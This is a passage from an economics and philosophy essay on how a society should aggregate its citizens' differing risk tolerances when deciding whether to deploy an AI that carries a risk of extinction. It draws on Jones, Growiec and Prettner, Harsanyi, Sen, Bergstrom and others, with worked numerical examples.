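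Nobody can sell insurance against extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or to collect. The risk-tolerant citizen could offer the others a larger share of the gains if things go well, but wealth alone can't raise the limit of someone with γ = 3 above 2.6%. Longer life could raise it further, which is another reason the limits depend so much on what AI does for medicine.

### If society can stop partway

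So far society has had to accept the whole gamble or refuse it. In Jones's simpler model, society chooses how long to run the AI. Each year adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society picks the number of years in advance, and then all the growth and risk happen at once.

A person should want to run the AI until a year of life is worth as many years' consumption as the growth rate divided by the risk. With these numbers the threshold is 10. Everyone starts at 6, so all three citizens want to begin, but they disagree about when to stop. (In this model Jones uses γ = 1 for the most risk-tolerant case, and we can do the same for the first citizen.)

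| γ | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the threshold falls to 5 and all three citizens refuse to start. For a short enough run they have the same limit, the growth rate divided by six, which is about 1.7% risk for a year of 10% growth. They disagree only as they get richer, because γ determines how fast the value of life rises with consumption. If a government can take small steps, its citizens therefore agree at first, and it has to decide whose preferences count for more only later.

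If the government adds up the three citizens' utilities with equal weights, it runs the AI for about 5.4 years and accepts a total risk of 5.2%. (In this model, equalizing the value of present life has the same effect as equalizing the value of a marginal dollar.) The first citizen would like another 35 years, but after 5.4 years the other two together lose as much from each further year as the first one gains.

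This result is much more moderate than the 83% for infinite consumption, even though the most risk-tolerant citizen now has unbounded utility. It is more moderate because society never has to choose between nothing and everything. However, the model assumes that the government can switch the AI off at any time and that no danger remains afterwards. If the danger comes from a system that humans can't switch off, society must again accept or refuse one large gamble.

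### Growiec and Prettner's much lower limits

Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question in their April 2026 paper and get much lower answers for anyone with γ above 1. They compare a world in which consumption grows by 1.75% a year with one in which a fully automated economy, run by AI, grows by up to 40% a year unless the AI turns out to be misaligned and kills everybody immediately. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, their planner would accept a risk of 45.4% at γ = 1 and 0.28% at γ = 1.5, which is the value they consider realistic. At γ = 2 the limit is about one in 87,000. At γ = 0.7 the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. (One passage of the paper gives the limit for γ = 1.5 as 0.0028%, but their table and their later discussion both give 0.28%.)

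With γ = 2, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% risk, while Growiec and Prettner's accepts only one in 87,000, even though they assume faster growth, which should raise the limit. The main reason is how they set the value of life. Like Jones, they put the utility of death at zero, but they also give zero utility to a person at subsistence. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. An average American consumes close to $47,000 a year, so subsistence would be about one dollar a year.

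When γ is above 1, nearly all of the utility in this function comes from the first few doublings of consumption above subsistence. People today are so close to maximum utility that more wealth adds almost nothing, while death takes away almost everything. We can express this as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and then see how the limit changes if we replace that value with Jones's six and keep everything else the same.

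| γ | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Value of a year of life that it implies | Limit if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 11 years' consumption | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 years' consumption | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 years' consumption | 8% |

Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth 430 years of consumption. Jones's figure comes from estimates of what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death, which are uncertain, but not by a factor of seventy. So the 0.28% should not be used as a guide to what people would accept. It would be a better guide if we had another reason to think extinction is far worse for each person than their own willingness to pay suggests, but the formula does not give one.

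The paper also shows how one citizen can largely determine the social limit when the others accept almost no risk. If the planners with γ = 1, 1.5 and 2 were three citizens with equal stakes, the social limit would be 15.2%, of which the citizens with γ = 1.5 and 2 would together contribute less than 0.1 percentage points.

Growiec and Prettner note that it is unclear how differences in risk aversion, patience and concern for equality would combine across a population, calling this "an uncharted territory". They also doubt that anyone will combine them, arguing that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the decision. The public record of such people, they argue, suggests an unusually low aversion to existential risk. In that case the social limit would be the leaders' personal limit. Growiec and Prettner suggest reading their results for γ of 1 or less as a partial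 picture of that situation. On this reading, moving the decision from their realistic planner to a leader with γ = 1 raises the limit from 0.28% to 45.4%.

### Does society have a risk aversion of its own?

Economists often avoid the problem by assuming a single planner with a single γ. If they choose a middle value, so that a society of cautious and bold people is moderately cautious, the planner can make choices that everyone opposes.

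Suppose society contains only the citizens with γ = 1.01 and γ = 3, and the planner has γ = 2. The first option is a 4% chance of an AI that brings infinite consumption, and otherwise no AI. The second is an AI that brings 10% growth but has a 2% risk of killing everyone. By Jones's formula, both citizens prefer the first option. The citizen with γ = 1.01 values the small chance of infinite consumption, and the citizen with γ = 3 wants to avoid the 2% risk. The planner prefers the second option, because the near-certainty of faster growth is worth more to them than either the chance of infinite consumption or avoiding the risk. So the planner would impose a risk of extinction that neither citizen wants to take.

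Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, proved a more general result. He keeps Harsanyi's framework, with the weak Pareto rule, and adds a condition that seems hard to deny: if every member of society becomes more risk-averse, so does society. Together, these imply that one individual's risk preferences determine society's preferences, as long as people's rankings of riskless outcomes stay the same.

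Under the standard definition that Hayashi uses, one person can be more risk-averse than another only if they rank riskless outcomes in the same way. Otherwise we couldn't tell whether they disagree about risk or about the outcomes. The extra condition therefore implies that society's ranking of riskless outcomes must not change when its members become more risk-averse. But by Harsanyi's theorem, society's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and a person who becomes more risk-averse has a more sharply curved utility function. If two people have positive weights, this changes how society ranks some riskless distributions of income between them. The ranking stays the same only if one person has all the weight.

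Society can accept a higher risk of AI catastrophe when its members become more risk-averse. Suppose that one person now consumes 100 and another consumes 4, and that a successful AI would give each of them 49. Society gives them equal weights, and death has a utility of zero. If both are risk-neutral, with utility equal to consumption, total utility is 104 without the AI and 98 with it, so society refuses the AI even if it is perfectly safe. If both become more risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of consumption, the total is 10 + 2 = 12 without the AI and 7 + 7 = 14 with it, so society accepts a risk of catastrophe of up to 14.3%. The richer person opposes the AI in both cases, and the poorer person's limit falls from 92% to 71%. Society's limit rises because the same change in utilities also makes society care more about equality.

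Hayashi sees two possible responses. We can accept that people's attitudes to risk should affect how society judges distributions of income even when no risk is involved, as economists already do when they design taxes using utility functions that reflect those attitudes. Or we can stop treating attitudes to risk as a taste for which each person is responsible, and give up the rule that society must follow unanimous preferences between lotteries. For AI, the first option seems easier to accept. It means that society has no single degree of caution for every decision, and that its limit for a particular AI depends partly on who would gain from it.

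Eden (2020), in *Welfare Analysis with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences*, takes something like the first option. She asks how much society should pay to reduce inequality. Economists usually answer by imagining a person who might turn out to be anyone in society and asking how much that person would pay to avoid the risk of being poor. But when people differ in risk aversion, it isn't clear whose attitude the imaginary person should have. Eden uses everyone's. She first finds each person's certainty equivalent, the sure amount they consider as good as the lottery of being anyone in society. Those amounts form a new lottery, and she repeats the process until the amounts converge.

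For example, suppose one person has $10,000 and another has $40,000, and one of them has γ = 1 and the other γ = 2. The person with γ = 1 would accept $20,000 for certain instead of an even chance of either amount, and the person with γ = 2 would accept $16,000. Repeating the step with these two amounts gives about $17,890 and $17,780, and further rounds settle at about $17,830. Society should be indifferent between the present distribution and one in which both have $17,830. This method doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, because every step uses amounts of money.

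We could apply the same procedure to AI by starting with each person's certainty equivalent for the AI gamble. If an AI would multiply consumption by ten, three citizens with γ = 1, 2 and 3 have personal limits of 27.7%, 13.0% and 7.6%, and society would accept a risk of up to about 16%, close to their average. The procedure also respects unanimity, since the final amount rises whenever everybody's certainty equivalent rises. However, society's ranking of lotteries is no longer a weighted sum of its members' utilities, so by Harsanyi's theorem society can't be following expected utility.

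## Whether the sum measures welfare or only preference

In the gamble on infinite consumption, the citizen with γ = 1.01 had a stake of 5,300 and the citizen with γ = 3 a stake of 325, although Jones's formula gives their present lives similar values (about 350 and 317). If these numbers measure welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes, then unlimited wealth would make the first citizen's life about fifteen times as good as it is now, but the second's less than 3% better. The first citizen's greater willingness to gamble is weak evidence for such a large difference in welfare.

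### The objection

Harsanyi believed that he had justified utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. His justification requires each person's utility to measure their welfare, an assumption that is easy to make without noticing. The forum post *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* supposes that a nice meal is exactly as good for someone as a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a long-lost relative. It then restates this as the claim that finding the relative is 1,000 times as good as the meal.

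Amartya Sen objected to this step in Harsanyi's argument. He argued that utilities derived from choices between lotteries help to predict those choices, but that we don't have to use them when we talk about welfare. In his view Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" whose sum could be the good of society. Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991) surveyed the dispute and added that different sets of numbers can represent the same ranking of lotteries. Cubing every lottery's expected utility, or applying any other increasing function to it, leaves the ranking unchanged.

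Ana's utilities are 0 for catastrophe, 80 for no deployment and 100 for success. If we square the number for every lottery and divide by 100, they become 0, 64 and 100. Deploying at a 20% risk used to score 80, the same as not deploying, and now both score 64, so her limit is still 20%. But we can no longer find the value of a lottery by averaging the values of its outcomes. Ana's choices fit both scales, even though the step from death to her present life is four times as large as the step from her present life to success on the old scale and less than twice as large on the new one.

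Suppose the squared numbers are the true measure of welfare for both Ana and Ben. A society that adds their utilities with equal weights would prefer a utility of 60 for each of them to 100 for one and 0 for the other, because 120 is more than 100. But the first outcome gives each of them a welfare of 36, while the second gives one of them 100 and the other 0. Society would be choosing a total welfare of 72 over 100, which no utilitarian would do.

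A society that did maximize expected total welfare could accept a risk that both Ana and Ben reject. A successful AI would raise Ana's welfare by 36 and Ben's by 9.75, and their combined stake is 200, so the social limit would be 22.9%. The society would therefore deploy at a 22% risk, although Ana's limit is 20% and Ben's is 5%. If people are cautious about their own welfare, a government cannot always maximize expected total welfare and also respect unanimous preferences.

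Mongin and Pivato warn that Sen's point shows only that utility need not measure welfare. A critic would need a separate argument to show that it does not, and Mongin and Pivato think the most vehement critics have confused the two claims.

### Replies on Harsanyi's behalf

Harsanyi thought his dispute with Sen was only about words. He took Sen to be proposing that society maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities while refusing to call those utilities welfare, and he described this as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". He was right about the formula, since P* is the same whatever we call the numbers in it. But a government that wants to treat its citizens equally has to know what the utilities measure before it can choose the weights.

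John Broome doubted that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another, as opposed to which is better. If he is right, Sen has no independent measure of welfare to compare with utility. Expected utility theory can then supply the measure. On this measure, one benefit is twice as good as another if an even chance of the larger is worth as much as the smaller for certain. Weymark replied in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) that Broome had identified a real feature of expected utility theory, but did not think it answered Sen.

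In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves (2017) develops a similar defence using an example about parcels. If one cubic parcel is "twice as big" as another, it needs a doorway twice as wide only if "twice as big" refers to side length rather than volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which is meant. She argues that "well-being" was probably vague in the same way before the 1940s. People agreed on which lives were better, but their usage didn't fix a precise scale. Harsanyi could therefore choose a scale, much as a physicist may decide which of two quantities in relativity to call "mass", and then ask whether utilitarianism is true on that scale. On this view, Sen's question of whether utility is really welfare is only about the meaning of a word.

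Greaves also considers scales that don't depend on gambles, such as counting the distinguishable steps of happiness between two states. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) proposes a related unit for comparing people, the smallest difference that a person can notice. On such a scale, two people who would notice the same improvements from AI would gain equally from it, even if they would accept different gambles. Greaves worries that the steps may not all matter equally. There might be many more steps between two very happy states than between two miserable ones, even if the two differences matter equally. Preferences between gambles at least reflect how much a change matters.

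*Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) gives the best argument against Broome and Greaves, using a case about pain. Suppose you care only about how well a certain person is doing, and you know that they are in pain. You could learn either that they are in more pain and like taking risks, or that they are in less pain and dislike risks. If utility is welfare, then at some levels of pain you should be indifferent between the two. But surely you should hope for less pain. The same seems true of wealth. If two people lead equally long, healthy and rich lives after a successful AI, we can't conclude that one life is going better because that person used to be bolder about gambles.

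Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to answer Sen on his own terms, starting with an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, as Bentham would have done. They assume the observer can extend this ranking to lotteries while following expected utility and respecting unanimous preferences. By Harsanyi's theorem, some weighted sum of people's utilities must then rank the riskless outcomes in the same order as the sum of their welfare. If people's fortunes can vary independently enough, this is possible only when each person's utility is a straight-line function of their welfare. Ana's and Ben's squared numbers fail this test, because the two sums gave different answers on whether 36 each is better than 100 and 0. When utilities pass the test, any observer who satisfies Harsanyi's axioms maximizes a weighted sum of welfare.

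The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the observer can extend the ranking. If people are risk-averse about welfare, no such extension exists, and Sen could take the proof as a reason to give up either total welfare or the Pareto rule. Greaves makes the opposite objection, that the welfare numbers in the proof have no meaning until someone says what they measure.

### If boldness is separate from welfare

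Cibinel asks what follows if Sen is right and welfare has a scale of its own. In one example, two people have the same illness. One medicine will completely cure one of them and do nothing for the other, and each is equally likely to be cured. Another will certainly give both a partial recovery. Welfare is 10 after a full cure, 5 after a partial recovery, and 0 with the illness.

If both people like risk, they both prefer the first medicine, so by the ex ante Pareto rule it is better for society. Under statewise dominance, an option is at least as good overall if its outcome is at least as good in every possible state. The first medicine must therefore have a better outcome than the second in at least one state. Its two outcomes, (10, 0) and (0, 10), are equally good because they differ only in who recovers, so both must be better than (5, 5).

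If both people dislike risk, the same reasoning shows that (5, 5) is better than (10, 0) and (0, 10). The ranking of the outcomes has changed even though nobody's welfare in any of them has. Cibinel concludes that welfare can't be all that matters in judging outcomes, unless we give up one of the other assumptions.

This contradiction arises when the same society has to judge both the AI gamble and an AI that might enrich some people and not others. The gamble alone does not lead to it. Everyone dies in the catastrophe and everyone benefits from success, so society ranks the outcomes the same way however bold its citizens are.

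One response is to insist that every reasonable person is neutral about risks to their own welfare, which returns us to Harsanyi's interpretation. Another is what Cibinel calls the Risk-Priority View, in which society adds up utilities that reflect both people's welfare and their attitudes to risk. Harsanyi would arrive at this view if he accepted Sen's objection and kept the Pareto rule.

On the Risk-Priority View, attitudes to risk can decide who should receive a benefit even when nobody is gambling, and it is hard to see why they should. Suppose welfare levels of 2, 5 and 10 have utilities of 2, 5 and 10 for a person who is neutral about risk, and 3, 5 and 8 for a cautious person. Society would then give a benefit of 10 to the neutral person and a benefit of 2 to the cautious one, and would be indifferent about who received a benefit of 5. Cibinel proves that a theory can avoid this, while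 keeping the Pareto rule and dominance, only by sometimes ranking one outcome above another even though each person has the same welfare in both.

### What a large stake means for the social limit

If death has a value of 0 and a person's present life a value of 1, then success is worth 1/(1 − p*), where p* is their personal limit. Someone with a limit of 90% values success at ten present lives, and someone with a limit of 99% at a hundred. Suppose nine citizens have limits of 5% and a tenth, Dora, has a much higher limit. The last two columns of the table show the social limit when everyone's present life counts equally and when everyone's stake does.

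| Dora's limit | Value of success to Dora | Equal present lives | Equal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 49% | 13.5% |
| 99% | 100 | 91% | 14.4% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 99% | 14.5% |

If utility measures welfare and Dora's present life is as good as anyone's, a utilitarian should accept the high limits in the third column. Success would give her as much as a hundred present lives, which outweighs what the other nine could lose. But a high limit can also mean that present life is bad. Perhaps Dora is in constant pain that only the AI could cure, and after success her life would be about as good as everyone else's. Assuming equal stakes would then be more accurate, and the social limit would be about 14%.

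Dora's choices between gambles are the same in both cases. Greaves's defence doesn't help here, because it concerns the scale for one person's welfare, and Greaves sets aside comparisons between people. A government that wants to add up welfare would have to look at Dora's health and circumstances, and ask her what her life is like.

Now suppose that Dora's life is as good as the others' today and would be as good as theirs after success, and that she is simply bolder. Her welfare then gives no reason for a limit of 91%. It doesn't establish 14% either, because her present life and her stake both equal everyone else's in welfare, and no utility scale can make both equal. The Risk-Priority View leaves the choice of scale open.

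Equal stakes seem the better choice for a decision about extinction. They give each citizen the same influence, and the limit hardly changes if Dora, asked about a risk she has never faced, answers 99.9% instead of 99%. But they would give Dora very little weight in decisions about small risks to her present life.

A government could also drop the Pareto rule and add up welfare directly. If success would make every life 25% better, the government's limit would be 20%, whatever Dora thought about risk. But if all ten citizens had limits of 5%, this government would still deploy at a 15% risk, against all their wishes. Anyone who thinks people should decide which risks to their own lives are worth taking has a strong reason to reject this approach.

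### The impartial observer

In 1953, two years before the aggregation theorem, Harsanyi published an argument that, unlike the theorem, supplies equal weights. A poor person who recommends an income distribution that favours the poor may be impartial or self-interested, and an outsider can't tell which. Harsanyi therefore imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being each member of society. In his later version, the observer would take on that person's preferences as well as their circumstances.

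The argument needs three assumptions. First, the observer follows expected utility when choosing between lotteries over who they will be and what will happen. Second, an observer certain to be Ana would rank lotteries as Ana does, and likewise for everyone else. Third, society ranks policies as the observer does when every identity is equally likely. Society therefore maximizes the average of people's utilities. With an even chance of being Ana or Ben, the observer arrives at the same 12.5% limit that equal weights gave before.

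The weights are equal, but the observer still has to decide how Ana's utility scale compares with Ben's. An observer who thinks it equally good to be Ana or Ben after success, and equally bad to be either after the catastrophe, accepts a probability of catastrophe of up to 12.5%. One who thinks their present lives equally good accepts up to about 13.1%. For Jones's three citizens and infinite consumption, the same choice moves the limit from 34% to 83%.

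It is also unclear whether anyone could take up the observer's position. Mongin and Pivato doubt that an observer, Alice, could know enough about Cleopatra or Shakespeare to adopt all their preferences. An observer who gives up all their own preferences may also no longer be a particular person making a judgment.

Suppose the observer thinks that being the citizen with γ = 1.01 is exactly as good as being the citizen with γ = 3, whether both are dead, living as they do now, or enjoying unlimited wealth. An observer who follows expected utility would then set the same limit on the probability of catastrophe in either role. But the second assumption, that the observer defers to each citizen's attitude to risk, requires a limit of 93% for the first and 2.6% for the second. So the observer must either believe that the two citizens differ in how well off they are in at least one of these outcomes,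 or stop deferring to their attitudes to risk.

An observer who stops deferring to citizens' attitudes to risk has to use their own. With γ = 2 they would accept at most a 7% risk of extinction in return for infinite consumption, and with γ = 1.01 at most 93%, even if every citizen disagreed. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik pointed out in 1968 that Harsanyi's assumptions give the observer a particular attitude to risk, and that this attitude is subjective, so different observers will arrive at different social rankings. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people who did not know their place in society would choose the option with the best worst case. Under that rule, they would refuse any risk of extinction, provided that the worst-off person's present life is better than death.

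Mongin and Pivato also describe a 2010 proposal by Simon Grant and colleagues, which lets the observer treat uncertainty about who they will be differently from uncertainty about what will happen. Society then adds up an increasing function of each person's expected utility instead of the expected utility itself. The square-root society in the discussion of Harsanyi's axioms is an example.

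## Counting people's concern for one another

Everyone in the examples so far has cared only about their own life. Real people also care about their children, their friends and sometimes strangers, and Harsanyi's theorem includes these preferences too. If Ana would refuse a gamble for Ben's sake, her ranking of lotteries reflects that, and so does her utility. A government that adds up utilities then counts Ben's life once in his own utility and again in hers.

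### How care changes the weights

Let vᵢ be person i's own welfare, and let cᵢⱼ be the weight that person i gives to person j's welfare, compared with a weight of 1 for their own. Person i's utility is

Uᵢ = vᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼvⱼ

where the sum runs over everybody else. If society adds up these utilities with equal weights, person j's welfare ends up with a total weight of 1 + Σ cᵢⱼ, which is 1 for j's own concern plus all the concern that other people have for j.

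On the scale that makes a small increase in today's consumption equally valuable for everyone, the three citizens with γ = 1.01, 2 and 3 had a social limit of 17.6% for an AI that brings 10% growth. The next table shows the limit when they care about one another.

| Concern for others | Weights on welfare (γ = 1.01, 2, 3) | Social limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 17.6% |
| Everyone gives everyone else half the weight they give themselves | 2, 2, 2 | 17.6% |
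| The other two each give half to the most cautious citizen | 1, 1, 2 | 14.3% |
| The other two each give half to the boldest citizen | 2, 1, 1 | 23.0% |

When everyone cares equally about everyone else, all the weights double and the social limit from Harsanyi's sum stays at 17.6%. The personal limits change from 35.0%, 4.9% and 1.9% to 23.0%, 14.8% and 14.3%, because each citizen now takes some account of what the AI would do for the others. At a 10% risk, a vote of two to one against the AI therefore becomes a unanimous vote in favour.

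That result depends on the citizens and the government using the same scale to compare people. If the citizens care about one another as in the table's second row, but the government rescales their utilities to give everyone an equal stake, the limit is 17.3%, up from 13.9% with equal stakes and no concern for one another.

When Ana and Ben care about each other, Ben's happiness makes Ana happier, which in turn makes Ben happier, but the total effect is finite if each gives half weight to the other's total utility. Ana's total utility is then U_Ana = v_Ana + ½U_Ben, and substituting the matching equation for Ben gives U_Ana = 4/3 × (v_Ana + ½v_Ben). Ben's is the same with the names exchanged. Both have the factor 4/3, so it drops out of the limit.

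Concern between generations can change the social limit, because the old may care more about the young than the young do about the old. The 80-year-old and the 20-year-old in the first section, with eight and 60 years left to live, had limits of 71% and 25% for an AI that would add 20 years to both lives. If the older person gives the younger one's years half the weight of their own, the older person's limit falls to 44%. The social limit then falls from 37% to 34%, but it stays at 37% if the younger person cares as much in return.

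### Payments for other people's benefit

Economists faced the same problem in valuing public projects. A common method is to ask people what they would pay for a project and compare the total with the cost. Many people would pay for the benefits to others, and the amounts can be large. Viscusi, Magat and Forrest surveyed people in Greensboro, North Carolina, who said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

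Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, a working paper that he published in final form two years later, explains the problem with a couple who are thinking of renting a larger apartment. Alice would pay $100 a month for a study and Bob would pay $100 for a lounge. Each would also pay $50 for the other to have their room. The extra rent is $250. If we count all the payments, the benefits are $300 and they should move. But suppose they move and split the rent. Each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them, and each is also sorry that the other has made the same bad bargain. Alice's utility changes by

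(100 − 125) + ½(100 − 125) = −37.50

and so does Bob's. The total of $300 included the $50 that Alice attaches to Bob's lounge but left out the $62.50 that she attaches to his share of the rent.

This doesn't depend on how they split the rent. Let n_A and n_B be what each gains privately after paying, and let c be the weight each gives to the other. Their utilities change by n_A + c·n_B and n_B + c·n_A, which add up to (1 + c)(n_A + n_B). If the rent is more than the $200 the rooms are worth to the people using them, n_A + n_B is negative, so at least one of them loses. If the rent is below $200, they can split it so that both gain. The correct test therefore uses only the private values.

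If Alice and Bob are instead buying a safety measure that protects both of them, each may care whether the other lives but not how much money the other has. Each would pay $100 for their own safety and $50 for the other's, and the cost is again $250, split equally. Alice's utility changes by 100 + 50 − 125 = +25, and so does Bob's. Alice doesn't mind Bob having less money, so nothing offsets the $50 she would pay for his safety, and the same is true for Bob. All $300 should therefore count. Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety*, proved that payments for others' safety count in full if and only if altruists care about other people's safety and nothing else that affects how well off those people are.

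For the cases in between, suppose that Alice minds each dollar Bob pays as much as losing k dollars herself, and that Bob feels the same about her. They should then accept the safety measure if it costs less than 300/(1 + k) dollars.

| k | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|
| 0 (cares only about the other's safety) | $300 |
| ¼ | $240 |
| ½ (cares about the other's welfare as the other sees it) | $200 |
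| 1 | $150 |

In the last row, Alice and Bob care more about each other's money than about each other's safety, so the right value is lower than the sum of what each would pay for their own safety. Long makes the same point about whole populations in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*. Standard estimates undervalue life if people care mainly about each other's safety and overvalue it if they care mainly about each other's wealth.

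Bergstrom's rule has an exception. If Alice cared twice as much about Bob's money as about her own, and Bob cared only about himself, then a project that cost her $10 and gave him $8 would please them both, though it wastes $2. Giving Bob the $10 directly would please them both more. Bergstrom therefore assumes that people have already made every gift that would benefit everyone. Even then, a large project can fail the private test and still benefit everyone. *Non-paternalistic altruism and welfare economics* (Flores 2002) likewise finds that a test based on selfish benefits can reject good projects.

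Economists disagree about whether to count altruistic payments. According to Bergstrom, Paul Milgrom argued in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993) that only private values belong in the total, and Michael Hanemann replied that a payment made out of altruism is as legitimate as any other. Hanemann's reply is fair as a claim about people's motives, but Alice and Bob would still both regret the move.

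It is hard to find out which kind of altruism people have. Andersson and Lindberg (2008), in *Benevolence and the value of road safety*, report an attempt in the Swedish city of Örebro. Respondents considered an imaginary device that would remove its user's risk of death or severe injury in traffic. Those who would rent one for a friend or relative then had to say whether they would spend the same money on a voucher, which the other person could exchange for the device or use for something else. Someone who respects the other person's own priorities should be willing to buy the voucher. Respondents accepted it only when the price was low, which suggests that many cared about safety in particular. But people also offered significantly less for a public programme that would protect the whole city than for a device that would protect only themselves. Andersson and Lindberg call the earlier evidence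 on altruism inconclusive.

### Care for welfare and care for survival

The same distinction affects the limit for AI. Ana's utilities are 0, 80 and 100, and Ben's are 0, 95 and 100. Suppose first that each gives the other's welfare half the weight of their own. Then suppose that each cares only whether the other is alive, and values this at 50.

| Concern for the other | Ana's limit | Ben's limit | Social limit |
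|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Welfare, at half weight | 15% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Survival only, worth 50 | 13.3% | 3.3% | 8.3% |

If Ana cares about Ben's welfare, his possible death is a reason for her to accept less risk, and his possible benefit from the AI is a reason to accept more. If she cares only about his survival, her loss in a catastrophe rises by 50 while her gain from success stays the same. This increases the denominator of her limit but not the numerator, so her limit falls. The same happens to Ben, so the social limit also falls, even though they care about each other equally.

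If a pollster asks Ana for her limit, her answer will probably already include her concern for other people. The pollster can separate out that concern by also asking what limit she would set if only her own life were at stake. To learn which kind of concern she has, the pollster could adapt the Swedish voucher and ask whether, if Ben wanted to take a risk that affected nobody else, she would want him to be able to. If she respects his judgment of his own welfare, she would say yes whenever the risk was below his own limit. If she cares only about his survival, she would rather he took no risk at all.

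### What is different about extinction

When one person dies, others grieve. Kimball-Stanley (2018), in *The “Relationship Premium”*, argues that standard cost-benefit analysis ignores such effects on the loved ones of the people a regulation protects. Extinction would leave no survivors to grieve, so it would not cause this harm.

The economist Thomas Schelling described a small case of this in 1968, quoted in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016). A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft has a defect, but nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they split up among the planes. Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to fly together, because that nearly eliminates the chance that some of them will have to mourn the others.

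We can't carry over what people would pay to protect their relatives from traffic, because part of that money would be for sparing themselves grief. If the 50 that Ana attaches to Ben's survival is 30 for the grief she would feel and 20 for his sake, only the 20 is relevant to extinction, which would leave no one to grieve. With the same split for Ben, the social limit is 10.4% instead of 8.3%. Grief could even raise the limit above what people would otherwise accept. Without the AI, most people will one day lose a parent, a partner or a friend, and an AI that cured diseases would delay those losses.

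The wish to avoid grief doesn't explain why most people find extinction especially terrible. Compare an event that is certain to kill a randomly chosen half of humanity with one that has an even chance of killing everyone. Each person's chance of dying is 50% in both. Suppose that being alive is worth 100 to a person, or 70 if they are in mourning, and being dead is worth 0. Their expected utility is 35 in the first event and 50 in the second, so someone who wanted only to live and to avoid grief would choose the gamble on extinction. Now suppose that they also value humanity's survival at h, whether or not they live to see it. Their expected utility is then 35 + h in the first event and 50 + h/2 in the second, so they choose the certain loss of half of humanity if h is greater than 30.

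Living people's wish for humanity to continue works like a concern for survival in the formula, since humanity continues both if the government refuses the AI and if the AI goes well. It adds to everyone's stake and to nobody's gain. If Ana and Ben each value it at 100, as much as their own stake, the social limit halves to 6.25%. Spreading this concern evenly over the population doesn't cancel its effect, as it did for care about one another's welfare. (Whether people who are not yet born have a claim of their own is a separate question.)

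Posner and Sunstein (2020) argue that regulators should count people's moral concerns, because people lose welfare when others compromise the values they care about, and that willingness to pay is the best measure of the loss. If they mean a loss that people feel, the argument doesn't carry over to extinction, because nobody would be left to feel it and only the dread beforehand would count. If a person is worse off whenever something they deeply want fails to happen, the loss is real even though nobody experiences it. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require a choice between these views, because it needs only people's rankings of lotteries. On either view, someone who ranks extinction lower for humanity's sake will accept a lower maximum probability of catastrophe.

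Wishes about humanity's future can also raise the limit. If Ana wants people to settle other planets, believes that only a successful AI would make this possible, and values such settlement at 50, her limit rises from 20% to 47%. A government that counts the wish for humanity to survive has no obvious reason to ignore this one.

### Whether to remove such preferences first

Some concern for other people is hostile, and counting it can leave the disliked person with no say. Suppose two of the three citizens dislike the most cautious one so much that each subtracts half of that citizen's welfare from their own. The cautious citizen's total weight is then 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, and the social limit rises from 17.6% to 23.3%.

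Harsanyi did not accept this. In the 1970s he argued that society should exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice from the sum. He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and goodwill towards one person can't require us to help that person hurt someone else. Excluding these preferences can conflict with the Pareto rule. Suppose Ana and Ben hated each other so much that each subtracted twice the other's welfare from their own. A successful AI that gave each of them a welfare of 100 would then give each a utility of 100 − 200 = −100, so both would prefer the catastrophe, which has a utility of 0. The Pareto rule would require society to prefer extinction too, which is a strong reason to filter preferences before adding them.

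The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude more. He distinguished personal preferences, which are about what a person will have, from external preferences, which are about what other people will have. He objected to counting external preferences even when they are kind. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preferences, each swimmer benefits from an admirer's preference as well as their own. On this view, equal treatment means that nobody's interests count for more because other people like that person. In the table of the three citizens, the cautious one counted twice as much as either of the others for that reason, and a person with no family or friends would count only once.

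But removing kind preferences can lead society to override a unanimous decision. Suppose two parents each have 20 years to live, their grown daughter has 60, and an AI would add 20 years to each life. The parents value their daughter's years as much as their own, and for simplicity nobody has any other concern for anyone else.

| | Gain in years | Stake in years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each parent, own life only | 20 | 40 | 50% |
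| Each parent, including the daughter | 40 | 120 | 33.3% |
| Daughter | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| Society, each person's own life only | 60 | 160 | 37.5% |
| Society, including the parents' concern | 100 | 320 | 31.3% |

At a 35% risk, all three refuse the AI. A government that doesn't count the parents' concern would deploy it for the parents' benefit, against their wishes.

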